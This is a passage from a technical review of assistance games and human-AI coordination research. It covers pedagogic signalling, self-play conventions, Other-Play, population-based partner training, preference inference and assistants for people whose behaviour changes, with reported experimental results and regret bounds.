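A pedagogic robot doesn't have this limit. A person who wants the tall shape has a reason to put their block on top, because removing all doubt makes the robot more likely to respond correctly. A robot that expects people to do this can take a block at the side as a clear sign that the person wants the wide shape.

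Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies when a game is "action-separable". Each goal must have its own signalling actions, which are not the best choice for anyone with a different goal. Signalling must also not reduce the players' reward below what they would get if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Checking the condition and computing the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions open to each player.

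The condition is restrictive because no two goals can share a signalling action, so a person who signals in one turn needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The paperclip example from 2016 fails the condition in two ways. It has infinitely many goals but only three actions for the person, and making one of each item leaves some people slightly worse off. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where an action only partly identifies a goal.

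### Average reward or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also claim that the pedagogic robot is "corrigible", meaning that a person can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand. (The word more often describes a system that doesn't resist being corrected or switched off.) They say this advantage holds regardless of how accurate the model of the person is, and offer it as a different way to look at Milli and Dragan's result.

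The two papers don't contradict each other. With $b = 0.3$ and perfectly reliable players, the payoffs in the block example give these average scores:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.4 | 2 |
| Literal person | 1.4 | 1.3 |

This is the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved, with a tie in the middle. But the pedagogic robot loses only 0.1 points when the person isn't signaling and gains 0.6 when they are, so it does better on average if more than one person in seven signals.

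When the wide shape is rarer, more people have to signal for the pedagogic robot to do better. For any $b$ below one third, it has the higher average if the share of people who signal is more than $(1-3b)/(1-b)$, which is 78% for $b = 0.1$ and 98% for $b = 0.01$. When a goal is very unusual, a robot that takes every block at the side as a request for it will build the wrong shape for many literal people who wanted the usual one. A literal robot will never build the unusual shape, even for people who signal that they want it.

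So the choice depends partly on whether we care more about average reward or about everyone having some way to get what they want. The second seems important for an assistant that could do real harm by pursuing the wrong goal. But people can use this kind of control only if they know the code. A literal person who puts a block at the side without meaning anything by it hasn't really chosen the wide shape.

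The block example is also a weak test of a robot's ability to read signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed all their results for two goals, using simulated players. From the position they analyse, the pedagogic robot's best response is to put its block at the side whatever the person does, so a robot that always did this and inferred nothing would score just as well. Putting the block at the side works because it leaves the decision to the person, which may be a good idea in general but doesn't require any theory of teaching.

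The signals also depend on the person expecting the robot to make some mistakes. If a literal robot always makes its best move and $b$ is below one third, the person's choice doesn't affect the result, so they have no reason to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by having the person imagine a robot that sometimes errs. But if $b = 0.1$ and the imagined robot is fairly reliable (a Boltzmann parameter of 10), someone who wants the tall shape gains only about six millionths of a point by putting their block on top, which only a perfectly rational person would notice and act on.

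A designer who trains an assistant with simulated partners doesn't have to decide between the two readings in advance. If half the partners in the block game signal and half are literal, the best response to a block at the side is to build the wide shape when $b = 0.3$, but not when $b = 0.1$. The assistant can learn this in training, but only for the proportion of signallers the designer chose. Among real people that proportion will probably change, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect people to teach more deliberately as they gain experience with a system.

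## Conventions between training partners and how varied partners weaken them

An assistant learns some conventions from its training partner. These are arbitrary ways of coordinating that have nothing to do with goals and work only between partners who both learned them. For example, the players in each LILA pair tended to open with a step in the same direction, and that direction differed between training runs.

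*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game that depends almost entirely on conventions. Two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, the pair earns 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing.

Suppose a designer trains two pairs by self-play, a form of joint training in which one learning program controls both players. Pair A might settle on the third lever and pair B on the seventh. Each pair scores perfectly until someone swaps their members:

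| | Assistant from pair A | Assistant from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Partner from pair A | 1 | 0 |
| Partner from pair B | 0 | 1 |

Cross-play is the practice of testing agents with partners from other training runs. If $\pi_H^i$ and $\pi_R^i$ are the partner and assistant from run $i$, the cross-play score of $n$ runs is the average over all the swapped pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_H^i, \pi_R^j).$$

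If each run settles at random on one of the nine levers that pay a full point, agents from two different runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so their expected cross-play score is about 0.11. They would do better to pull the lever that pays 0.9, the only one that stands out. But self-play never settles on that lever if training goes well, because partners who train together can always get 1.

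### Self-play agents with real people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether conventions cause problems when agents work with people. They built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate for 20 points. They used five small kitchens, including one where the cooks have to get past each other in a ring-shaped corridor and one where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

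Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play. The second trained in a population of three networks that practised with one another, while the program regularly replaced the worst network with an altered copy of the best. The third trained with a network that imitated human players. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and fitted this imitator to some of them. They fitted a second imitator to the rest and used it as a test partner in simulation.

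Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Overall, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

However, Carroll and colleagues had first removed 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the games with uncooperative players back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). They suspect that these players, who had been told the agent was an AI, were testing its limits. Real users will presumably test an agent's limits too.

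The self-play agents' mistakes looked like conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why self-play has worked very well in competitive games like Go but can fail when an agent and a person share a reward. In the competitive example, an opponent who plays worse than expected can only help the agent, which gets 7 points instead of the expected 3. In the shared-reward example, the agent goes left because a perfect partner would then secure 8 points for both of them. The person chooses differently, and both get 1 point, the worst result available.

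This counts against training an assistant with a single jointly trained partner. Joint training maximises $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ over both policies, and nothing in that objective makes $\pi_H$ resemble a person. If an inhuman routine earns slightly more reward, training favours it, and the assistant becomes a best response to a partner unlike any real person. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents predicted people's moves much less accurately than networks trained to imitate people.

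The study is about coordination rather than goals, though, because everyone in Overcooked knows the aim is to serve soup. In LILA's human study, the assistants seemed to coordinate with people well enough, and most of the loss came from misreading which fruit each person wanted.

Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation of their result. The imitation network played erratically, so the agent may have benefited from practising in a wider range of situations, whether or not its partner resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later experiments with varied partners suggest it may be partly right.

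### Relabelling the game

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, exploits the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of states, observations and actions that leaves all the probabilities and rewards as they were. Instead of maximising the score with its usual partner, the agent maximises its average score with randomly relabelled versions of that partner:

$$\max_{\pi_H, \pi_R}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_H, \phi(\pi_R))\big].$$

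In the lever game, randomly relabelling the nine identical levers makes a partner who favours the third lever equally likely to pull any of them. Agreeing on one of the nine in advance is then worth only 1/9. The relabelling doesn't affect the lever that pays 0.9, so agreeing on that one is still worth 0.9, and training settles on it. In practice, the program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every round.

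Hu and colleagues tried this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or number. A perfect score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them separately for each player. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the random seed and the shape of the network:

| Training | Score with own partner | Cross-play score |
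|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting whether cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

You couldn't guess from the first row's score of 23.97 that these agents are nearly useless with anyone else. Predicting which cards are playable makes no use of symmetry, yet it helped slightly more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on solid information.

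Shuffling the colours removes conventions that depend on a particular colour, such as using one colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but not conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one of the Other-Play agents still used any colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Across pairs of games with the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, worse in 3 and equally well in 2.

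The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. That score isn't far below 22.07, but the agent did much worse with people. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, and this comparison suggests it isn't sufficient.

Other-Play also doesn't account for what labels mean to people. In the earlier example, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. If the designer treats swapping the buttons alone as a symmetry, a relabelled partner uses the matching code half the time and the crossed code half the time, so a button press conveys nothing and the assistant is right only half the time. If the designer treats only swapping both the buttons and the objects as a symmetry, the swap leaves each code unchanged, and training may settle on either. Neither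 choice leads reliably to the matching code, which most people would use without thinking.

Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best rule if the partner's designer follows it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls this proof informal. It restates the problem as choosing an algorithm to recommend to everyone who might play a random game without labels, but a human partner hasn't received such a recommendation.

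The designer must also supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find. They instead use a ladder of agents, each responding to the one below, much like the ladder from literal to pedagogic players. Hu and colleagues had tried such ladders in Hanabi without success. By training all the levels at the same time, Cui and colleagues got competitive results, including when their agents played with a bot that imitates human play.

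### A population of partners

Another remedy is to train the assistant with many partners who have different conventions, so that it can't rely on any one convention. This doesn't help in the unmodified lever game. If each of 32 training partners has settled on one of the nine best levers, the assistant can do no better than guess, and a new partner will match its guess one time in nine.

But suppose the players pull levers ten times and can see the results. The assistant can learn to copy the partner's first pull, which earns an average of 1/9 + 9, or about 9.1 points, with anyone who keeps pulling the same lever. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with most of these partners. So varied partners can teach an assistant to adapt, provided it has time to do so before mistakes become serious.

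Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built such a population for Overcooked and called the method Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting network. Save a copy of each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent, which has a recurrent memory, to respond as well as possible to partners drawn from them at random.

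The different starting networks give the partners different conventions, and the saved copies give them different levels of skill. Training the 32 agents separately helps keep them different, because agents that learn by playing with one another tend to become alike. If the partners were not frozen, they would adapt to the new agent, and it would have less need to adapt to them.

To find out which kind of variety helps, Strouse and colleagues removed the partly trained copies, then varied the size and memory of the partners' networks instead. The table shows the average number of soups served with partners the agent had not trained with.

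| Test partner | Different seeds and skill levels | Different seeds only | Different seeds and networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Adding partners of different skill made the largest difference, even when the test partner was an expert, though it also tripled the number of partners. The bottom row partly reflects training, because a third of the population was untrained networks. Still, the agent trained only with experts could achieve almost nothing with an unskilled partner.

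Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played twenty one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a network that imitated people (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Participants also preferred it as a partner. The agent used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

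An agent trained without any human data beat one trained with a human model, which seems to support the explanation that Carroll and colleagues doubted. But Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues did. They report that the imitators trained on those games still performed comparably.

The population leaves out a lot of human behaviour. A half-trained network may be clumsy in different ways from a beginner who understands the recipe but forgets where the plates are. All the experts in the population want to serve as much soup as possible. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't teach an agent to infer preferences. They also acknowledge that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

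Some later methods vary the partners on purpose instead of relying on different starting networks. One method, LIPO, trains each partner to score badly with the others, which pushes them towards incompatible conventions. Partners trained this way can learn to sabotage the game, which a later method called CoMeDi tries to prevent. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also changes what partners are rewarded for, for example by adding or deducting 5 points whenever they pick up an onion. This comes closer to varying the goal, but the designer still has to think of which events to reward or penalize.

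### Generated partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, argue that no list of separate partners can cover everything people do in a complex task. Their method, GAMMA, learns to generate new partners from recorded games played by people, a population of agents, or both.

An encoder network $e$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises the player's style as a short list of numbers $z$. A decoder network $p$ receives $z$ and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

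$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(z \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution. The decoder can then usually turn a new $z$ drawn from that distribution into a plausible player, possibly one whose style lies between those of two recorded players. The assistant trains with a newly generated partner each round. A designer who has a few games played by people can draw $z$ from the region where those games fall.

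Liang and colleagues tested assistants with real people in Overcooked and report significant improvements over both assistants trained directly with the same simulated populations and earlier methods that used human data. They also found that training on human data was highly effective, especially in a more complex kitchen they had designed. This contradicts Strouse and colleagues' result on whether varied partners can replace human data, but both studies found that more varied partners helped.

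The generator can miss behaviour that its recordings don't contain. Liang and colleagues show that generated players cover a larger region than the original ones on a map of $z$, but they only hypothesise that human behaviour is likely to fall in that region. A style halfway between two recorded styles may also be one that nobody has. For example, if some recorded cooks go clockwise and others go anticlockwise, a generated cook halfway between them may fail to settle on either direction.

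### Varied surroundings

A designer can also vary the task instead of the partners. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but proposed training one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens. An agent trained only in a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor can learn that everyone goes clockwise, but that convention doesn't help in a kitchen without a ring. Carroll and colleagues hoped that self-play across many kitchens would force agents to learn the general protocols that people use.

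This is probably too optimistic. Changing the surroundings removes conventions that depend on a particular place, but conventions that work everywhere can survive. For example, "keep left when someone approaches" and "keep right" both work in any kitchen, so two training runs can settle on different rules. Changing the surroundings alone also doesn't prepare an agent for partners who are slow or distracted, or who have different goals.

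### Assistive robots and unfamiliar preferences

Overcooked and Hanabi are very different from the help a disabled person might want from a robot. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulated test that is somewhat closer. A robot arm and a humanoid work together on one of five tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm in bed, or repositioning a weak arm. The humanoid can cooperate, for instance by lifting its arm or moving its mouth towards the spoon.

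Hinckeldey and colleagues create partners by training robots and humanoids together on a shared reward. The humanoids have different disabilities, such as tremors or weak joints, and different preferences about how they are helped. Each has preferred ranges of speed and contact force, some level of aversion to repeated touching, and its own weighting of these preferences. The researchers then discard the robots and keep 630 humanoids for each task. Swapping partners showed that some pairs had developed strategies that worked only with each other.

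In the main experiment, a new robot trains with only five frozen humanoids, the ones with the strongest preference for speed, and then works with the other 625. Hinckeldey and colleagues chose this split to make the test hard. The robot scored significantly worse with the unfamiliar humanoids, and almost all of the loss came from failing to meet their preferences, not from failing at the task. By the researchers' upper bounds, preferences account for half of the maximum reward in scratching and bed bathing, and about 29% in the other three tasks. The loss shrank considerably when they used more training partners, or chose both the training and test partners at random from the whole population.

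The robot probably failed because it had practised with people who cared mostly about speed and never learned what to do with the numbers that describe a preferred force. It didn't have to infer what people wanted, because the program includes the humanoid's preferences in each agent's observations. It was also an ordinary network without memory, so it had little means of inferring anything from a partner's past behaviour. An assistant that has to infer such preferences could fail in the same way, even when its inferences are correct.

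Since every partner is a trained network, the test doesn't show how well the robots would work with people. Hinckeldey and colleagues say that these networks don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

### Inferring an unknown partner's reward

Multi-agent training can also be combined with an explicit estimate of what the partner wants. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou et al., AAAI 2025) describes STUN, a method for joining a team whose reward is unknown. It represents a reward as a list of weights $B$, such as how much the team values survival compared with damage to the enemy.

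During training, a program draws random weights, and the assistants learn alongside surrogate teammates who pursue the corresponding reward. Unlike LILA's assistants, these assistants receive $B$ as an input, so they learn how to help with many different rewards. In use, STUN estimates $B$ by comparing the real teammates' moves with recorded moves by teammates whose weights it knows:

$$P(B \mid m_1, \dots, m_n) \propto P(B) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_j K(m_i, m_j)\, \frac{K_R(B, B_j)}{\sum_l K_R(B, B_l)}.$$

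Here $m_i$ is a teammate's move and its situation, and $m_j$ is a recorded move and situation from a teammate with weights $B_j$. The functions $K$ and $K_R$ are close to 1 for similar items and close to 0 for very different ones. A set of weights is therefore probable if recorded teammates with similar weights made similar moves. The assistants then act on an unbiased estimate of the weights, without further training.

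Zhang and colleagues argue that using the single most probable reward would not guarantee the best behaviour. In the fruit game, an assistant that did this would take a lemon because it was probably the right fruit, even when a wrong fruit loses 3 points. Using the average reward avoids this mistake but discards information. If a wrong fruit loses 1 point and the belief is 50%, both fruits are worth 0 on average, as they would be to someone who doesn't care about fruit. An assistant that sees only these averages can't tell that it's worth staying close to the person to learn more.

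Zhang and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft battles. On one map, with eleven kinds of unfamiliar teammate, none of them human, STUN earned an average reward of 2.31 and had the best score with nine of them. Assistants that had trained with the same kind of random rewards, but received no estimate of $B$, averaged at most 1.80. Explicit inference thus scored higher in one of the few direct comparisons with training on varied rewards alone. The comparison is a good test of implicit inference only if the other assistants had enough memory to adapt to their teammates.

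STUN produces a readable estimate of the reward, but it still depends on training partners. It interprets each new move using recorded moves from teammates with known rewards or from the surrogates. If real teammates pursue the same rewards in a different style, the estimate can be wrong despite high confidence.

### What robustness to a wrong human model can mean

Some simple arithmetic shows how far practice with varied partners can protect an assistant. Let $q(z)$ be the share of training partners of type $z$, and $p(z)$ the share of real people of that type. Let $\ell(z)$ be how many points the assistant loses with type $z$, compared with an assistant built for that type alone. If no type is more than $k$ times as common among people as it was in training, then

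$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[\ell(z)] \le k\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\ell(z)].$$

The mix of partners can therefore be wrong by a small factor without doing much harm. If one training partner in a hundred is noisy but everyone in a household is, then $k$ is 100, and an average loss of 0.02 points in training could become 2 points in that household. If people step away from the fruit they want and no training partner did, no such $k$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

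An assistant may still cope with people unlike its training partners, because networks generalise. Tests with held-out agents measure some of this ability, but in Assistax the same training procedure produced both the 625 unfamiliar humanoids and the familiar ones. Networks that imitate people are also an incomplete test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared how such networks and real players divided the cooking and serving with their partners in three Overcooked kitchens, and the networks covered only part of the real players' range.

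The experiments with real people are the best evidence that training with varied partners helps with partners outside the training population. They support a fairly narrow claim, because the players in both Hanabi and Overcooked already agreed on the goal. For an assistant that has to infer the goal, "robust to misspecification" can so far mean only that it copes with partners who resemble its training partners, including in how their actions reflect their goals.

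## People whose behaviour changes

An assistant trained with partners who closely resemble the person it will help can still do badly later if that person changes. In the fruit game, someone collecting lemons may decide halfway through that they would rather have plums, which changes the goal $\theta$. Someone who still wants lemons may get tired and start wandering, which changes the policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ but not the goal. Someone may also notice that the assistant always follows them and start leading it towards the right fruit, so that their policy depends on what the assistant has done.

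An assistant whose training partners never changed their minds will be slow to notice when a person does. Suppose again that partners step towards the fruit they want with probability 0.9. After six steps towards lemons, the odds on lemons are 531,441 to 1. If the person then switches to plums, the assistant needs to see six steps towards plums before its belief in lemons falls back to 50%, but the round ends after ten turns, before that can happen.

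Suppose instead that training partners change goals with probability 0.1 between one step and the next. After six steps towards lemons, the assistant's belief that the person wants lemons is 98.6%. One step towards a plum lowers it to 47%, and another lowers it to 9%. But this assistant overreacts to stray steps. If the person's goal never changes, the belief after that first step towards a plum should still be 99.998%. A designer can make an explicit model equally flexible by adding the probability of a change to Bayes' rule, so the example doesn't favour either method.

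### How much a change can cost

Let $\pi_H'$ be the person's new policy. The assistant's sensitivity to the change is the return it loses compared with a best response to $\pi_H'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\, J(\pi_H', \pi) - J(\pi_H', \pi_R).$$

This doesn't penalise the assistant for the person becoming harder to help. If someone starts moving at random, the return may fall a lot, but no other assistant could infer their goal from their movements either.

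For small changes, there is a simple bound. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every situation the old and new policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, meaning that they never disagree by more than $\epsilon$ about the probability of any set of moves. Imagine playing the same round twice with the same assistant and the same luck, once with each policy. While the two rounds are still identical, we can match up the random choices so that the person makes the same move in both with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The chance that the rounds have come apart by turn $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon t$, and once they have, the rewards on that turn differ by at most 1. Adding up the turns gives

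$$\big|J(\pi_H', \pi_R) - J(\pi_H, \pi_R)\big| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon t = \frac{\epsilon T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2.$$

Suppose the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ was a best response to the person's old policy, and let $\pi^*$ be a best response to the new one. Switching the person from the new policy to the old one lowers the return of $\pi^*$ by at most $\epsilon T^2$. Under the old policy, $\pi^*$ does no better than $\pi_R$. Switching back to the new policy lowers the return of $\pi_R$ by at most $\epsilon T^2$. So the sensitivity is at most $2\epsilon T^2$.

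With ten turns and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the return of any fixed assistant moves by at most 1 point out of a possible 10, and a previously optimal assistant loses at most 2 points against the new best response. The tighter expression in the middle gives 0.55 and 1.1. The number of turns is squared because one unusual move early on can affect every later turn. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ the looser bound on sensitivity is already 10 points, so it is uninformative for someone who changes a lot.

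This argument does not depend on how the assistant works. It gives the same guarantee for a program that applies Bayes' rule to a written model and for a recurrent network trained with simulated partners, so the claim that implicit inference is less sensitive to changes in behaviour needs separate evidence. Varied training might provide such an advantage, but an assistant trained with many types of partner is usually not a best response to any one of them. If it fell short of a best response to the person's old policy by $\delta$, the bound rises to $2\epsilon T^2 + \delta$.

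### People who are still learning what they like

Some changes in behaviour are predictable. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a person who drinks either coffee or tea each morning. They will enjoy one (worth 1 point) and not the other (worth 0), but they don't yet know which. They lose 0.1 points each time they make the drink themselves. If the person knew their own taste, a robot could watch them for one day and make the same drink every day afterwards. If the person is still guessing, this robot copies a random choice forever and earns an average of 0.5 points a day. Without the robot, the person would have earned 0.9 points a day after trying one drink. The robot does better by making a drink on the first day, so that the person learns which one they like, and watching what they choose on the second.

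*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies this in an experiment with four options and fifty rounds. Each option gives 1 point with a fixed probability that nobody knows at first. In every round, the person suggests an option, the assistant chooses which one the pair gets, and only the person sees whether it gave a point. The person's suggestions change as they learn which options give points more often, even though their preferences stay the same.

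The simulated people, each of whom had their own recurrent assistant, followed these rules:

- Mostly greedy: suggest the option with the best record so far, but 10% of the time suggest one at random.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: suggest the last option again if it paid, and otherwise switch to another at random.
- Thompson sampling: suggest each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.
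- Upper credible limit: favour options that might still turn out to be good, with some randomness.
- Informed: know the best option from the start and suggest it, apart from the same 10% of random choices.

The researchers then paired each assistant with every kind of person. The table shows how much the assistant added to the total reward compared with the person choosing alone. The columns give the rule the assistant's training partner followed.

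| Person's rule | Mostly greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +1.28 |

If we treat the assistant trained with a matching partner as the best response, the sensitivity is 4.31 points when an assistant trained with a Thompson sampler helps a mostly greedy person. It is only 0.27 when an assistant trained with a mostly greedy partner helps a Thompson sampler. The assistant trained with the mostly greedy partner helped all four kinds of learner, and the researchers hope to find out which groups of people a single assistant can serve.

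Some of the losses come from imperfect training. For someone who follows the upper credible limit, the Thompson-trained assistant did slightly better than the matching assistant, which would be impossible if the matching assistant were a best response. Another test used a person who follows the Gittins index, a nearly optimal way to learn in this setting. Even the matching assistant reduced that person's reward by 0.71, although it could have avoided any loss by accepting every suggestion.

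Each of these assistants trained with only one kind of learner. The researchers didn't compare them with an assistant that uses an explicit model of the same learner, so it is unclear whether implicit inference does better or worse than explicit modelling. The paper calls for research into how real people learn in such tasks.

### Informative people and robust assistants

A person who follows win-stay, lose-shift learns poorly alone, because they abandon a good option whenever it gives no reward. But with a matching assistant, the pair falls only 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help. The assistant can tell from each of the person's suggestions whether the last option gave a reward, so it has almost as much information as if it had seen the reward itself.

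This depends on both players using the same code. Someone who switches after a win and stays after a loss reveals just as much information, but the assistant would mistake every win for a loss and efficiently search for the worst option. As a partial remedy, Hadfield-Menell suggests letting the person's own choices take effect on some turns. Switching away from a good option then makes the person worse off, so they have a reason to use the more natural code. But they also have less freedom to use their choices purely as signals, so the assistant learns less from them.

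A much simpler assistant works with a whole class of learners. It tries every option on a fixed schedule, at growing intervals, and otherwise chooses whatever the person has suggested most often. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* proves that the share of bad choices this assistant and the person make approaches zero over time, as long as the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The assistant doesn't need to know anything else about how the person learns. Without the scheduled trials, a greedy person and an assistant that copies their favourite can get stuck on a bad option permanently. Even with the trials, Hadfield-Menell notes that the pair may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best option.

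### Two learners over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what happens when the goal can change every round. A round consists of one move by the person, who sees the current goal, and one reply by the assistant, which sees only that move. Both then learn the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. In symbols, their assistance regret is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H^*,\, \pi_R^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^*, \pi_R^*; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_R^t; \theta_t).$$

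Here $T$ is the number of rounds rather than turns, $\theta_t$ is the goal in round $t$, and $\pi_H^t$ and $\pi_R^t$ are the policies the players use in that round. The first sum is the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have received, and $\alpha$ is the share of it the players are trying to match. Sensitivity compares the assistant with the best reply to whatever the person does, whereas assistance regret also includes the reward lost because the person could have acted more helpfully.

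A person's goal can change every round without causing a problem, because a policy already covers what to do for each goal. If the person always shows a given goal in the same way, the assistant can learn the right reply to each move. Learning is harder when the person is also revising how they show their goals.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues handle this by giving the person a plan. After each round, the person's algorithm uses all the goals so far to compute a good policy for each player. The person follows their half, and the assistant has to discover the other half by trial and error. The regret then splits into two parts:

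1. The reward that the plan itself would lose against the best fixed pair, even if both players followed it.
2. The reward lost because the assistant isn't yet following its half of the plan.

The plan's recommendation stays the same for long stretches and then switches. The second part is bounded by the assistant's tracking regret, which is the reward it loses against the best sequence of assistant policies that changes only between stretches. With $p$ stretches, standard algorithms keep this regret to roughly $\sqrt{Tp}$. The paper's planning algorithm loses about $\sqrt{T}$ and switches about $\sqrt{T}$ times. Substituting $p = \sqrt{T}$ gives a total regret of about $T^{3/4}$, leaving out logarithms and the numbers of possible moves.

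The average loss per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy through a sequence of moves, the regret falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average loss takes only four times as many rounds.

Both results hold for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. If the best pair of policies would average 0.9 points a round, the players are guaranteed only to average about 0.57 eventually. To see why a stronger guarantee is hard to get, suppose a person has ten possible signals and hundreds of possible goals, and each of the assistant's actions satisfies some of those goals. The assistant can attach only one action to each signal, so the players have to find the ten actions that together satisfy the most goals. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing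 more than 63% of the best answer to such a problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that no efficient learning algorithm can beat 63% in all assistance games, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The limit doesn't matter much for games as small as choosing between lemons and plums, where a computer can try every pair of policies.

The most important limitation is that the theorems specify the person's learning algorithm as well as the assistant's. A real person would have to remember every past goal, solve a demanding optimisation problem, and change their behaviour only when the solution required it. In the version without a shared code, they would also have to ignore everything the assistant does, because the plan depends only on past goals.

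The result about tracking regret is more useful to a designer because it concerns only the assistant. It applies to any person who changes their policy only occasionally, as long as the changes don't depend on the assistant's moves. But the assistant has to see the reward after every round, which the assistant in the bandit experiment could not. The rates are also uninformative about short relationships. With five moves for each player and a constant factor of 1, the printed $T^{3/4}$ bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the players have met more than 200 billion times, though actual losses would probably be far smaller.

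The goals, too, must not depend on the players' behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose each goal after studying the earlier rounds, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With three goals and two signals, for example, the loss can be at least a sixth of a point per round. What real people want may well depend on what an assistant has given them, even though they don't pick their goals to defeat it.

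### People who adapt to the assistant

People adjust to an unfamiliar agent, unlike the fixed partners used to test for conventions. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *NestRL*, using a version of Overcooked where two cooks have to make the same one of three salads without discussing it. Agents trained with partners who each stuck to one salad succeeded 95% of the time with partners of that kind, but only 35% to 63% of the time with partners who were also trying to adapt. In those games, both cooks tended to wait for the other to choose.

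The researchers address this by training in levels. They start with hand-designed cooks who never change salads, train a set of followers with these cooks, freeze the followers, and then train the final agent with them. The followers learn to wait and see what their partner is making, so the final agent learns to choose first, and it chose first in about 80% of episodes. Biswas and colleagues applied this procedure to six kinds of network, and success with unfamiliar followers rose to between 68% and 92%. The increase was statistically significant across partners for four of the six.

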